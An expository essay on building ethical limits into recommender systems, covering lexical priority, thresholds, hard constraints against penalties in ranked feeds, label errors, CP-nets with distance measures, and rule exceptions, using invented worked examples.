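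People's choices can depend on the menu for reasons that aren't moral. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the second offer reveals something about the host. Shoppers may also pick the middle of three sizes because it seems a safe compromise. The cake choices alone don't show whether the guest is being polite or cautious, so a system that needs to know would have to ask.

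### Lexical priority, threshold and weighted sum

Once a designer stores a moral ranking separately from a preference ranking, the system needs a rule for combining them. There are three common structures:

- Lexical priority means that the moral ranking decides first, and preference only breaks ties, just as a dictionary looks at a word's second letter only when the first letters match.
- A threshold removes every option that falls below a minimum moral standard, and preference decides among the rest.
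- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so that a large enough gain in enjoyment can make up for a moral loss.

Suppose that Carla, the other vegetarian on the recipe service, scores dishes from 0 to 1 by how well they treat animals and by how much she would enjoy them. The threshold is 0.7, and the weighted sum gives 0.4 to the moral score and 0.6 to enjoyment. (The numbers are invented.)

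| Dish | Moral score | Enjoyment | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Cheese omelette | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Beef stew | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

Lexical priority selects the curry over the omelette, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. The other two structures select the omelette, which passes the threshold and which Carla would enjoy far more. Lexical priority and the threshold both select the curry over the stew, but the weighted sum selects the stew.

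Each structure therefore has a typical fault. A weighted sum can recommend beef to a vegetarian if the beef tastes good enough. Lexical priority gives up much enjoyment for a tiny moral gain, and if no two dishes have the same moral score, enjoyment never counts. A threshold avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide where to put it, and dishes that score 0.69 and 0.71 get very different treatment.

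Lexical priority is more plausible when the moral ranking has only two levels, permitted and forbidden. It then gives the same result as a threshold unless every option is forbidden. In that case the threshold leaves nothing to recommend, whereas lexical priority treats all the options as tied and picks the most enjoyable. If the only options for a child who likes being scared are two horror films, lexical priority would recommend the scarier one.

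A weighted sum can imitate lexical priority if the moral weight is large enough. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1 and unequal moral scores always differ by at least 0.1, the moral weight must be more than ten times the enjoyment weight. If moral scores can differ by as little as 0.001, it must be more than a thousand times as large. If both scores can take any value from 0 to 1, no finite weight is enough, because enjoyment can always outweigh a small enough moral difference.

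Rossi and Mattei describe two designs. One uses thresholds to find a compromise between a person's preferences and ethical principles, and the other lets the designer adjust how far the principles override the reward. So although the priority they give to ethical principles sounds lexical, meaning that the principles always come first, the designs don't necessarily make it that strict.

There are good reasons not to make every limit absolute. Greene, Rossi and colleagues warn in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016) that strictly applying a rule can produce an unacceptable result, and that rules may not cover situations nobody foresaw. For example, a ban on videos that mention self-harm could also hide a video explaining how to get help. They cite Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law when it fails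 in these ways. They propose hard constraints for basic ethical "laws" and soft constraints elsewhere, which a system may override if an individual bad action would still lead to overall good.

### Does a complete preference already include morals?

A defender of the single ranking can answer that Sen has defined preferences too narrowly. On this view, when Mira turns down the stew, she prefers not to eat it, all things considered, and her moral views are already part of that preference, along with her taste and her budget. The service would only need a more complete ranking.

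Sen's own mathematics partly supports this objection. He shows that a constrained choice can always be described "as if" the person were simply following a preference. For each menu, this new preference ranks the permitted options above the forbidden ones and orders each group by the person's real preferences, so the top option is the best permitted one. With three slices of cake, the guest behaves as if they ranked 120 g first, 100 g second and 140 g last.

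But this ranking may change with the menu. With only two slices, the guest behaves as if they preferred 100 g to 120 g. The defender can keep a fixed ranking by describing the options in more detail, so that "120 g when it is the largest" and "120 g when there is a larger one" count as different options. A recommender could similarly use the whole menu to score each item. However, if every option's description includes its menu, no two menus share an option. No choice can then contradict another, so any choices would fit the claim that people maximise a preference.

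A fixed ranking works much better for limits that don't depend on the menu. The parent's ban on horror and war films is an example. Consider this ranking:

1. *Robot Picnic*
2. *Otter River*
3. no film
4. *Midnight Attic*
5. *The Iron Trench*.

Whatever films are available, choosing the highest item on this list gives the same result as applying the parent's rule. Someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the child had a strict parent or just disliked frightening films. The objection is therefore right that one often can't tell a moral limit from a preference by behaviour alone.

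The distinction still matters when ratings or rules change. If new ratings raise the score of *Otter River* from 0.50 to 0.75, it should move above *Robot Picnic*, which has 0.70. If they raise the score of *Midnight Attic*, it should stay below "no film". The combined ranking doesn't record why each film is where it is, so the system can't use it to decide which of these updates to make. If the parent lifts the ban when the child turns twelve, a system that kept the reward separate can recommend *Midnight Attic* at once. A system that stored only the combined ranking has to relearn that the child likes horror.

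Mixing moral limits with preferences also affects other people's recommendations. If the service treats the child's obedience as dislike, collaborative filtering will match the child with people who can't stand horror and use the child's record to predict those people's tastes. The combined ranking also misrepresents the child's welfare, because it implies that the child would enjoy *Otter River* more than *Midnight Attic*.

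A designer can describe preferences and ethical principles with the same mathematics and still store them separately, which is roughly Rossi and Mattei's position. They argue that ethical principles, like preferences, rank possible decisions, so it is reasonable to try existing methods for modelling preferences on them. Using the same method for both makes them easier to compare.

### Should AI aim to satisfy preferences?

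The same dispute arises over what goals AI systems in general should have. Value alignment is the idea that a system should pursue only goals that fit human values. One approach is to find out what everybody prefers and choose whatever best satisfies those preferences overall. Greene and colleagues object that only combining preferences may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle.

Greene and colleagues ask whether moral principles could be modelled as the preferences of an extra, "dummy" agent. Suppose that three children vote on a film, and a parent's rule against *Midnight Attic* counts as a fourth vote. If all three children want the film, the rule loses by three votes to one. If the rule is a constraint instead, the film is excluded before the vote. Greene and colleagues note that constraints are the simplest way to model values, but that many values come in degrees and so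 resemble preferences. They propose combining principles and preferences without letting preferences override the principles.

Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that a system should count everyone's preferences, including those of people who never use it, such as the Muslims attacked on TipTop. This would help, but it might not be enough. Suppose that 90 viewers each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from an abusive post, and the 10 people it attacks each lose 5. The net gain is 90 − 50 = 40 units, so the system shows the post. It would withhold the post only if each person attacked lost more than 9 units.

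Another reply is to leave some preferences out. Harsanyi thought that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but he argued for excluding antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. If the system ignores the viewers' enjoyment of abuse, the total falls to −50 and the system stops showing the post. But the viewers' enjoyment is as real as any other, so ignoring it must rest on a moral standard that doesn't come from adding up preferences. Harsanyi's exclusion works like an ethical constraint, except that it limits which preferences count instead of which posts the system may show.

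The defenders' best argument may be that preferences at least come from the people affected, whereas a limit set by someone else can impose that person's morality on them. This worry about paternalism is serious, and it applies to both the parent's rule and any limit a platform sets. It applies much less to Mira, because the rule against beef is her own.

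## Hard limits and penalties on a ranked list

Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling uses a sports feed that shows three posts at a time. He doesn't mind an occasional mention of betting, so he asks the platform to show him at most one such post per screen. The platform has flagged its betting posts and has five posts to choose from. (The numbers are invented.)

| Post | Predicted utility | Flagged as betting? |
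|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | Yes |
| D | 0.6 | No |
| E | 0.3 | No |

Predicted utility is the score by which the recommender would normally sort the posts. Let *uᵢ* be the utility of post *i*, let *fᵢ* be 1 if the post is flagged and 0 if not, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the feed shows it and 0 if not. The task is to

maximise Σ *uᵢxᵢ*

subject to Σ *xᵢ* = 3 and Σ *fᵢxᵢ* ≤ 1.

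A minimum, such as at least one post about women's sport, works the same way with the inequality reversed.

Without the limit, the feed shows A, B and C, with a total utility of 2.4. The limit changes the feed to A, D and E and lowers the total to 1.8. Because the limit is a hard constraint, even if B's utility rose to 5, B would replace A as the one betting post rather than appear alongside it.

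### How a penalty differs

The platform could instead subtract a fixed penalty from each flagged post's score. A penalty of 0.2 lowers A to 0.7, B to 0.6 and C to 0.5, so the feed shows A, B and D, one betting post too many. Any penalty between 0.5 and 0.6 puts B below E but keeps A above it, so the feed shows A, D and E, as the man asked.

A much larger penalty can remove even the one betting post the man allows. If the platform also had an unflagged post with a utility of 0.25, a penalty of 0.7 would put A below that post too. The man would then see no betting posts, and the total utility would be 1.15 instead of 1.8.

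Suppose a second user has the same limit and the same scores, except that B scores 0.95. A penalty of 0.55 lowers B to 0.40 and A to 0.35. Both still rank above E, so this user sees two betting posts. A fixed penalty therefore can't guarantee the cap for every user. It is most likely to fail for people who respond strongly to betting posts, who may need the limit most.

Sometimes no penalty works, even for one user. Suppose a service can recommend one film to a viewer who accepts a violence rating of up to 1. Three films have ratings of 0, 1 and 2 and utilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The best permitted film is the one rated 1, but no penalty selects it, because the most violent film scores highest if the penalty per point of violence is below 0.3, and the non-violent film does if it is above 0.3. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the same failure can occur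 when engineers train a model with a penalty in its objective.

Ramirez and his co-authors also argue that penalties make it easy to relax a rule without anyone noticing. If an engineer raises the cap from one betting post to two, the rule has visibly changed. Lowering the penalty from 0.55 to 0.45 has the same effect on the first user's feed, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties can suit goals that are matters of degree.

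Penalties and bonuses also go out of date when other parts of the system change. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, tested this on YouTube by changing a ranking model in a way they knew would reduce a protected measure, an undisclosed property of the videos. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight in the ranking formula, and by 2.25% when software re-tuned the weight. The software takes random pairs of videos that YouTube has shown to a small share of viewers, calculates which video in each pair a given weight would favour, and chooses the smallest weight that meets the required minimum. The 2.25% fall was still larger than the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves the measure. The minimum also applies to an average over many recommendations, so it doesn't protect any particular viewer.

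### The shadow price

The table shows what happens to the first user's feed as the cap on betting posts gets tighter.

| Cap | Best list | Total utility | Utility lost by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 2.4 | – |
| 2 | A, B, D | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | A, D, E | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | No list of three exists | – | – |

In economics, the shadow price of a limit is the utility lost per unit of tightening. Tightening the cap from two to one lowers utility by 0.5, because the feed has to replace B (0.8) with E (0.3). A penalty of 0.5 makes these two posts tie, and a slightly larger one gives the right list. For the second user, the same step replaces A with E and lowers utility by 0.6. Each user therefore needs a penalty just above their own shadow price, but to find that price the platform has to solve each user's ranking problem.

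This is harder with real lists than with five posts, partly because order also matters. A common assumption is that the item in position *j* gets attention in proportion to 1/log₂(*j* + 1), which is 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three positions. A betting post would then get 47% of the attention on a three-post screen if it came first, but 23% if it came last. A platform may want to limit this share, called exposure, instead of the number of such posts.

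The system must also compute the list quickly. Users get frustrated with delays of more than 100 milliseconds, according to an article on Columbia Business School's website, and sending data back and forth takes about half of that. This leaves about 50 milliseconds for the computation.

### Predicting the price instead of calculating it

Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, avoid solving each user's problem while the user waits. Their method has three steps:

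1. Solve the full problem in advance for a sample of users, and record each user's shadow prices, one for each limit.
2. When a new user arrives, find the ten most similar users in the sample and average their prices, giving the closest users more weight.
3. Adjust the new user's scores by these prices and sort the items.

The experiment used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, with 750 users as the sample and 250 others for the test. Each user's list drew on the 1,000 films with the highest predicted utility for that user. Four kinds of film each had to get a minimum share of exposure (10% in lists of 50 films): films with gay characters, films about racial issues, films about freedom of speech, and science fiction. A fifth limit stopped the lists from favouring old films. Most of these limits are minimums, so their prices act as bonuses instead of penalties.

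A regression in the paper estimates that predicting the penalties for each user meets the limits about 90% of the time for lists of 50 films and 98% for lists of 500 or 1,000. Solving each problem from scratch raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points. It fell short of 100% because the solver can split a film between several positions, and turning its answer into a real list can breach a limit. Compared with predicting penalties for each user, using the same average penalties for everyone lowered the success rate by 15 points, and ignoring the limits lowered it by 82.

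The speed advantage was much larger. The prediction method typically took about 20 milliseconds to rank 1,000 films, well within the target. Solving the problem from scratch took about 4,400 times as long, or over a minute. These times exclude predicting how much the user will like each film.

The limits reduced utility only slightly. Ignoring them raised the total by less than 1 unit, and even a list of 50 films had a total of about 55. (A footnote gives this difference the opposite sign, but removing limits can't lower the best possible total.) With 1,000 appealing films to choose from, the recommender can usually find a good substitute. The betting limit, by contrast, reduced total utility by a quarter because the only substitute for B was E.

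In a second test, on news articles, the limits included a minimum of 30% for science and technology and a maximum of 10% for politics in the shorter lists. Predicted prices did no better than average prices, but the test had only six users.

*Fast and Ethical* (Tkachenko, 2024) reports almost perfect compliance in ranking 1,000 films. That is good enough for film variety, but a 98% chance of compliance would be too low for keeping self-harm videos away from children. A platform can quickly count the flagged items on a finished list, so it could check each list and, if necessary, correct it before showing it.

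### Other ways to meet the limit in time

Tkachenko and colleagues built on the method in *Online Ranking with Constraints* (2017), which learns one set of penalties from past sessions and applies it to everyone. That method can meet a limit on average while breaching it for many individuals. If there is only one limit, a platform can instead search for the right penalty during each request, as in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024). In the betting example, it might try a penalty of 0.4, find two betting posts in the resulting list, and try a higher penalty. Each trial halves the range in which the right penalty can lie.

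Spotify has tested a system that gives a bonus to tracks from a chosen group and adjusts it after each pick, so that the bonus grows when the playlist falls behind its target (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*). Suppose a playlist of ten tracks must include three from the group. At one setting, the system halves the bonus each time it picks a track from the group and raises it by 35% each time it picks a track from outside it.

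In a trial with about a million users, this method raised the group's share of listening by 5.44%, while a fixed bonus raised it by 3.60%. Users also skipped fewer tracks than with the fixed bonus, and total listening time didn't fall. But Moor and colleagues prove only a bound on how far a list can miss its target. They don't disclose what the chosen tracks were, so the target may have been commercial.

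*Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the classified advertising platform Avito uses to raise revenue while keeping a ranking within seven limits, which cover matters such as relevance and fraud. The method starts with the platform's current ranking and repeatedly swaps neighbouring items to increase revenue. If a swap breaches a limit, the method tries to repair the breach with the next swaps. The platform then shows the highest-revenue ranking found that met every limit. For a page of 50 items, an exact solver took 0.612 seconds on average, while the swapping method took at most 0.038. On logged searches, the method achieved 63% of the solver's revenue gain, and in a 14-day trial covering 56 million searches it raised revenue by 2%.

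This method can always fall back on the current ranking, because Avito defines its limits relative to that ranking. For example, a new list can't score worse on fraud than the current one. But if the current list already exposes buyers to too much fraud, the new one is allowed to as well. An ethical limit would need a standard that doesn't depend on what the platform already does.

A system can also build lists that follow the rules from the start. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) describes one for an advertising feed with over a billion requests a day and a time limit of 40 milliseconds. The paper claims the system fully satisfied the platform's business rules.

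### When the labels are wrong

All these methods count labels, so a feed can appear to meet a limit while breaching it. If the platform fails to flag post B, for example, the feed shows A, B and D, and the platform records one betting post when there are two. The cap also helps the unflagged post, because it removes correctly flagged posts that would have competed with it.

Such errors are common. In a random set of posts studied in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators found ten that deserved an automated label, and the social network had labeled six of them. The service also flagged harmless posts, such as body art that resembled self-harm.

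Harmful content is no easier to identify in video. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared four AI models with native speakers on 300 videos. The best model's agreement with the speakers was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), a text-only model identified harmful videos better than one with access to the videos themselves.

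A platform that knows how often its labels are wrong can allow for the errors. If each unflagged post has a 5% chance of being about betting, 20 of them should count as one betting post. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) use such probabilities to rank items fairly across social groups, and prove that no method can do much better with the same information. They assume that errors are random and independent, which is no longer true if a bookmaker learns which words trigger the betting label and avoids them in every post.

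Users could help by flagging what they don't want, but most don't. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Only about 29% of users had reported a video or asked not to see more like it, and most of those had done so for fewer than one video in 1,000. Watch time wasn't a good substitute for these reports, because people watched reported and unreported videos for similar proportions of their length.

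### When no list satisfies the limits

Hard limits can conflict. A news app may require each screen to have at least two reports about a war and at most one graphic item. If every report about the war that day is graphic, no list meets both limits. The platform can look for more articles or give one limit priority over the other, as lexical priority does with moral and personal rankings. If the platform uses penalties instead, it always gets a list, so it may not notice that the limits were impossible to meet.

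A single limit can also be impossible to meet. De Toni and colleagues use past reports to set the minimum score a video needs to be recommended. They raise this minimum until unwanted videos make up no more than a chosen share of recommendations. The guarantee covers only the average across users, so a limit of 1% would allow one user in ten to get 10% unwanted videos if the others got none. If the limit is zero, the system may have to remove every video.

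To avoid empty screens, the system replaces removed videos with ones that the user has already seen and not reported. Some users reported a video only the second time they saw it, which pushed the share of unwanted videos above the limit. Excluding videos that the user had skipped immediately the first time kept the share within the limit in tests. But the replacements made the ranking less accurate, and a feed full of repeats may bore people.

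Tkachenko and colleagues chose minimums that the catalogue could meet. The required share for each film topic fell from 10% in lists of 50 to 1.5% in lists of 1,000. This is reasonable in a test of speed, but on a real service, a minimum that falls whenever suitable films run short gives nobody a reason to acquire more of them.

### What a count leaves out

Chang and colleagues assume that software can measure each protected value in each item, just as it can count likes. In the film test, however, a film counts toward the minimum for gay characters if it is among the top 5% of films for that tag, so a film that mocks its gay character may count as much as one that treats him with respect.

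A second label could separate the two films, but people would have to agree on what counts as mockery. The annotators in the Bluesky study disagreed substantially about which posts were rude or intolerant. Better software can't settle such disagreements, because there is no agreed answer for it to learn.

Other values depend on the whole list. Suppose a news feed shows ten accurate reports of crimes, all committed by members of one minority. Together, the reports give a false impression of who commits crimes. The platform could cap the number of such reports, but only if someone had foreseen this particular way of misleading readers.

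## Comparing preferences with ethical priorities written as rules

The methods for ranked lists need a numerical score for how much a person would like each item, but people rarely describe their tastes in numbers, let alone their principles. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) proposes writing both as rules, such as "mild violence before graphic violence", so that a system can compare them. Rules also make decisions easier to explain. The paper warns that a system that learned ethics from examples might not be able to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and that biased examples could distort its judgements.

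### How a CP-net ranks options

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact set of rules about the features of an option. Each rule ranks the possible values of one feature, and the ranking may depend on other features. For example, a diner might prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat. This rule compares only meals that are otherwise identical, so it doesn't rank steak with white wine against fish with red.

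Suppose a film service describes each film by its length (short or long), its format (animation or live action) and its violence (mild or graphic). Noah, who is 13, has these tastes:

- He prefers short films to long ones.
- If a film is short, he prefers animation to live action. If it is long, he prefers live action.
- He prefers graphic violence to mild.

(Noah and his family are invented.)

A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that Noah likes less and leaves the others unchanged. Noah prefers one film to another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. For example, he prefers a short, animated, graphic film to a long, live-action, graphic one. Changing the short film from animation to live action makes it worse for him, and then making it long makes it worse again.

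For some pairs of films, no such chain exists in either direction. Noah's rules rank a short, mild cartoon above a long, graphic one on length but below it on violence, and they don't determine which attribute matters more. A CP-net therefore produces a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked.

To find Noah's favourite kind of film, the service picks the best value of each feature in turn. It picks short, then animation (because the film is short), then graphic. This is quick as long as the rules contain no loop, such as format depending on length while length depends on format. With loops, finding the best option can take too long to be practical.

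CP-nets also save space. Twenty features with two values each allow over a million kinds of film, but if no feature depends on another, twenty rules are enough to describe someone's tastes.

### Two nets and two thresholds

Noah's parents write their own net. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from now on that Noah prefers animation regardless of length, so the three features are independent.

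| Feature | Noah's net | His parents' net |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short before long | Short before long |
| Format | Animation before live action | Animation before live action |
| Violence | Graphic before mild | Mild before graphic |

Noah's parents want short films because of his bedtime. They have no view on format, but the distance calculations below require a rule for every feature, so they have copied his rule for format.

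*Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) gives two reasons for keeping the nets separate: different people can supply them, and the designer can decide how to combine them. A designer can also use the distance between the nets to compute Sen's rankings of rankings, ordering people's preferences by how close they are to a moral net.

Rossi and Mattei describe a procedure for combining the nets, which they developed with Andrea Loreggia and Brent Venable:

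1. Measure the distance between the two nets. If it is below a first threshold, follow the person's own preferences.
2. Otherwise, go down the person's preference order from the top until you reach an option that is an acceptable compromise. A second threshold sets how far this option may be from what the ethical priorities recommend.

People whose tastes are close to the ethical priorities can choose freely, and others get the acceptable option they like best. Whether this protects Noah depends on how the system measures distance.

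### Measuring the distance

The Kendall tau distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite orders. If one critic ranks three films A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, they disagree about one pair out of three.

CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, so Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, extended the measure. Each pair of options adds

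- 0 if both nets rank it the same way, or if neither ranks it
- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty *p*, at least 0.5 but less than 1, if only one net ranks it.

They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks. The result runs from 0 for identical nets to 1 for opposite ones.

The service's three features allow eight kinds of film, which form 28 pairs. Noah and his parents rank the four pairs that differ only in violence in opposite ways. Only one of the two nets ranks another ten pairs, each counting as *p* = 0.5, so the total is 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. Dividing by the 24 pairs that are ranked by at least one net gives a distance of 9/24 = 0.375. The distance would be the same if Noah and his parents disagreed only about length or only about format.

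This exact calculation quickly becomes slow as the number of features grows, since nine features already allow 512 kinds of film and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore devised two approximations that work directly from the rules.

The first, called O-CPD, arranges the features in an order and uses it to turn each net into a complete list. It sorts the films by the first feature, then breaks ties by the second, and so on, like a dictionary. The distance is the share of pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders:

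O-CPD = nSwap / maxSwap.

Here maxSwap is the number of pairs and nSwap is the number of reversed pairs. The system can calculate nSwap without writing out the lists. For features with two values each, every rule on which the nets differ adds

2^(*k* + *m* − 1 − *d*)

reversed pairs, where *m* is the number of features, *k* is the number of features that come later in the order, and *d* is the number of features on which the rule depends. With three independent features, *m* = 3 and *d* = 0, so reversing one rule gives

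- first feature: 2^(2 + 2) = 16 pairs, and a distance of 16/28 = 0.57
- second feature: 2^(1 + 2) = 8 pairs, and a distance of 8/28 = 0.29
- last feature: 2^(0 + 2) = 4 pairs, and a distance of 4/28 = 0.14.

If violence comes first, Noah's list puts all four graphic films above all four mild ones, and his parents' list does the opposite, which reverses 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If violence comes last, both lists begin with the two short cartoons, but in opposite order. The two films in each of the other three combinations of length and format are also swapped, so only four pairs are reversed.

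### How Noah passes the test

Suppose the service sets the first threshold at 0.2 and puts violence last. The distance is 0.14, so the service treats Noah's tastes as close enough to his parents' priorities, even though he always prefers the kind of violence they want him to avoid. It then recommends a short, graphic cartoon.

If violence comes first, the distance is 0.57 and Noah fails, so the service goes down his list. Suppose the second threshold accepts any film in the top half of his parents' list, which contains the four mild films. Noah's first four choices are all graphic, so he gets his fifth choice, a short, mild cartoon.

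The second threshold can fail too. If the service instead accepted any film that differs from the parents' favourite in at most one feature, it would accept Noah's first choice, which differs only in violence.

Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that the O-CPD can change with the order of the features. Putting moral features first isn't always possible, because each feature must come after those it depends on. Suppose that Noah now prefers live action, and that his parents object to graphic violence only in live-action films. Where they have no objection, they copy Noah's rules as before. Violence now depends on format, so it can come second at best. Noah and his parents differ on one rule, which adds 2^(1 + 2 − 1) = 4 reversed pairs. The distance is 0.14 again, and the service recommends live-action films with graphic violence, which his parents forbid.

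The second approximation, I-CPD, doesn't depend on the order. It gives independent features equal weight, so when Noah and his parents disagree only about violence, the distance is 1/3 and he fails the test. But this protection weakens as the service describes films in more detail. The table shows the distance for the same disagreement if the service adds seven independent features, such as the film's language, on which Noah and his parents agree.

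| Number of features | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD, violence first | O-CPD, violence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.255 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.001 |

With ten features, Noah passes the I-CPD test as well, although neither his tastes nor his parents' priorities have changed. He would still fail a test that used the exact distance, but that distance takes too long to compute.

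The procedure can also restrict someone whose tastes are harmless. Noah's sister Ella agrees with her parents about violence but prefers long, live-action films. With violence last, her distance is (16 + 8)/28 = 0.86. The service therefore rejects her first choice, a long, mild, live-action film, and goes down her list until it reaches a short one. Her parents want her to get to bed on time, but they are unlikely to rank that above keeping Noah away from graphic violence.

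Both errors arise because the first test applies to the person's tastes as a whole, while the parents object to particular films. Loreggia and colleagues write that priorities should override preferences when the two conflict, but any threshold above zero in the first test allows some conflict. The distance seems better suited to detecting a general drift. In one of their examples, an organisation checks a hiring committee's preferences against its diversity guidelines. A measure of the overall pattern is useful there because no single choice of candidate need break the guidelines.

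### The 2018 tests

Loreggia and colleagues tested how well the approximations match the exact distance. For each number of features from two to nine, they generated 1,000 random nets. They took three nets at a time and used each approximation to determine which of two was closer to the third. The O-CPD was wrong in about 9% of cases and the I-CPD in about 13%. With nine features, the exact calculation took about 33 seconds, and the approximations took 27 milliseconds.

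They also write that their approximation is never more than 10% away from the true distance, but that figure is an average, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In Noah's case, the O-CPD is 62% too low if violence comes last and 52% too high if it comes first.

Loreggia and colleagues used synthetic nets because they had no real data. Random nets have no moral features, so the tests couldn't show how often someone like Noah would pass. In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) also trained a neural network to learn distances between preferences, but a learned distance loses some of the transparency that made rules attractive.

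A film service would face another difficulty, because it has predicted scores for Noah rather than a list of his rules. Rossi and Mattei say it isn't yet clear how to measure the deviation between preferences learned from data and ethical principles written as rules.

### Giving the moral rule priority

The simplest way to prevent Noah's case is to leave violence out of the distance calculation. In *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues propose a framework that handles conditional preferences together with hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint would exclude graphic films, and Noah's net would then rank the mild ones. In a set of slides, Rossi outlines a similar approach that merges the moral net with the preference net and lets preferences decide only where they are consistent with the moral order.

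A hard constraint either allows a film or rules it out. If the parents want to grade violence instead of banning it, *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* suggests fuzzy constraints, which give each film the lowest of its scores. A film that scores 1 for length, 1 for format and 0.1 for violence gets 0.1 overall, whereas its average would be 0.7. Adding harmless features to the description can't raise the lowest score, so they can't mask a serious fault.

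If a service merges the nets, their rules may contradict each other. Suppose it combines Noah's rule "graphic before mild" with his parents' rule "mild before graphic if the film is live action". Each graphic live-action film then ranks both above and below its mild counterpart, so the service has to drop a rule.

Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study which rules to drop. One method removes as few rules as possible. Here it could drop either rule, since removing one is enough. Another removes as few rankings of films as possible. Noah's rule ranks four pairs of films, one for each combination of length and format, while his parents' rule ranks only the two live-action pairs, so this method drops the parents' rule.

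The result changes if the parents word their rule more broadly. Rauer and colleagues use CP-theory, a language that extends CP-nets and can express "mild before graphic, whatever the length and format". An ordinary CP-net can't give violence this priority over the other features. The broader rule ranks each of the four mild films above each of the four graphic ones, which makes 16 pairs, so the method keeps the parents' rule and drops Noah's. But how many films a rule covers has little to do with how serious it is. For example, a rule against videos that encourage a particular dangerous stunt would cover very few.

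In the general problem that Rauer and colleagues define, a designer could set any penalty for dropping a rule, and so could give moral rules a very high one. They study only the two penalties above. Both versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though their method worked on synthetic preferences. They found that removing the fewest rules usually kept the loss of rankings low.

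A common complaint about CP-nets is still that they are hard to compute with. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025), which looks for common ground between stakeholders, calls them perhaps the most convincing of several earlier ways to model preferences, but also less tractable.

### When people accept an exception

Giving a rule priority makes it more rigid. Noah's history teacher may ask the class to watch a graphic film about the First World War, and his parents might well agree.

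In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied how people decide on such exceptions, using the familiar rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, for a bathroom or at airport security, and judged whether people with various reasons could go straight to the front. The study's 25 reasons included, at the deli, needing to replace a dropped soup spoon, wanting more tap water and wanting to buy another soda.

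In a 2022 version of the paper, Awad and colleagues point out that getting a soda might delay the queue no longer than getting water, yet jumping the queue for soda seems less acceptable. To see what might explain such differences, they asked participants to estimate how each case would affect the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue.

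No simple rule fitted the answers. Participants' approval of queue-jumping varied by degrees from one reason to the next, whereas they would have agreed on each case if they had thought it always wrong, or wrong only for people who wanted the main service. Of their estimates, those of what would happen if everyone did the same correlated most strongly with their judgements. Estimates of how much the queue-jumper would benefit had no detectable effect.

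That last result matters for recommender systems because, if exceptions depended on how much the rule-breaker gained, a high enough predicted reward could get Noah an exception, and the limit would no longer be exogenous. The participants seem to have weighed the burden on others instead. But they may still have counted some of the benefit as part of the reason for breaking the rule, since one customer was a diabetic who urgently needed sugar.

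### A net with room for exceptions

An ordinary CP-net has no good place for facts such as "the teacher assigned this film", because the fact describes the situation and isn't something that Noah's parents prefer or dislike. Awad and colleagues therefore extended CP-nets to what they call SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variables:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as where the queue is and why someone wants to jump it.
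- Evaluation variables hold a person's estimates of the consequences.
- Preference variables hold the judgement, such as whether jumping the queue is acceptable.

The judgement can depend directly on the scenario, to model a quick rule such as "never at airport security". It can also depend on the evaluations, to model slower thought. In Noah's case, the scenario would include the teacher's request, and the evaluations might cover how much the film would upset him and what would happen if every pupil with such an assignment could watch a film like it.

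Awad and colleagues then tested whether SEP-nets could predict each participant's answer from the queue, the reason and that participant's own estimates. Their simplest version, SEP-Table, sorts each kind of estimate into four bands. For each band, it looks up how most people with the same reason and an estimate in that band answered, then combines the results into a single prediction.

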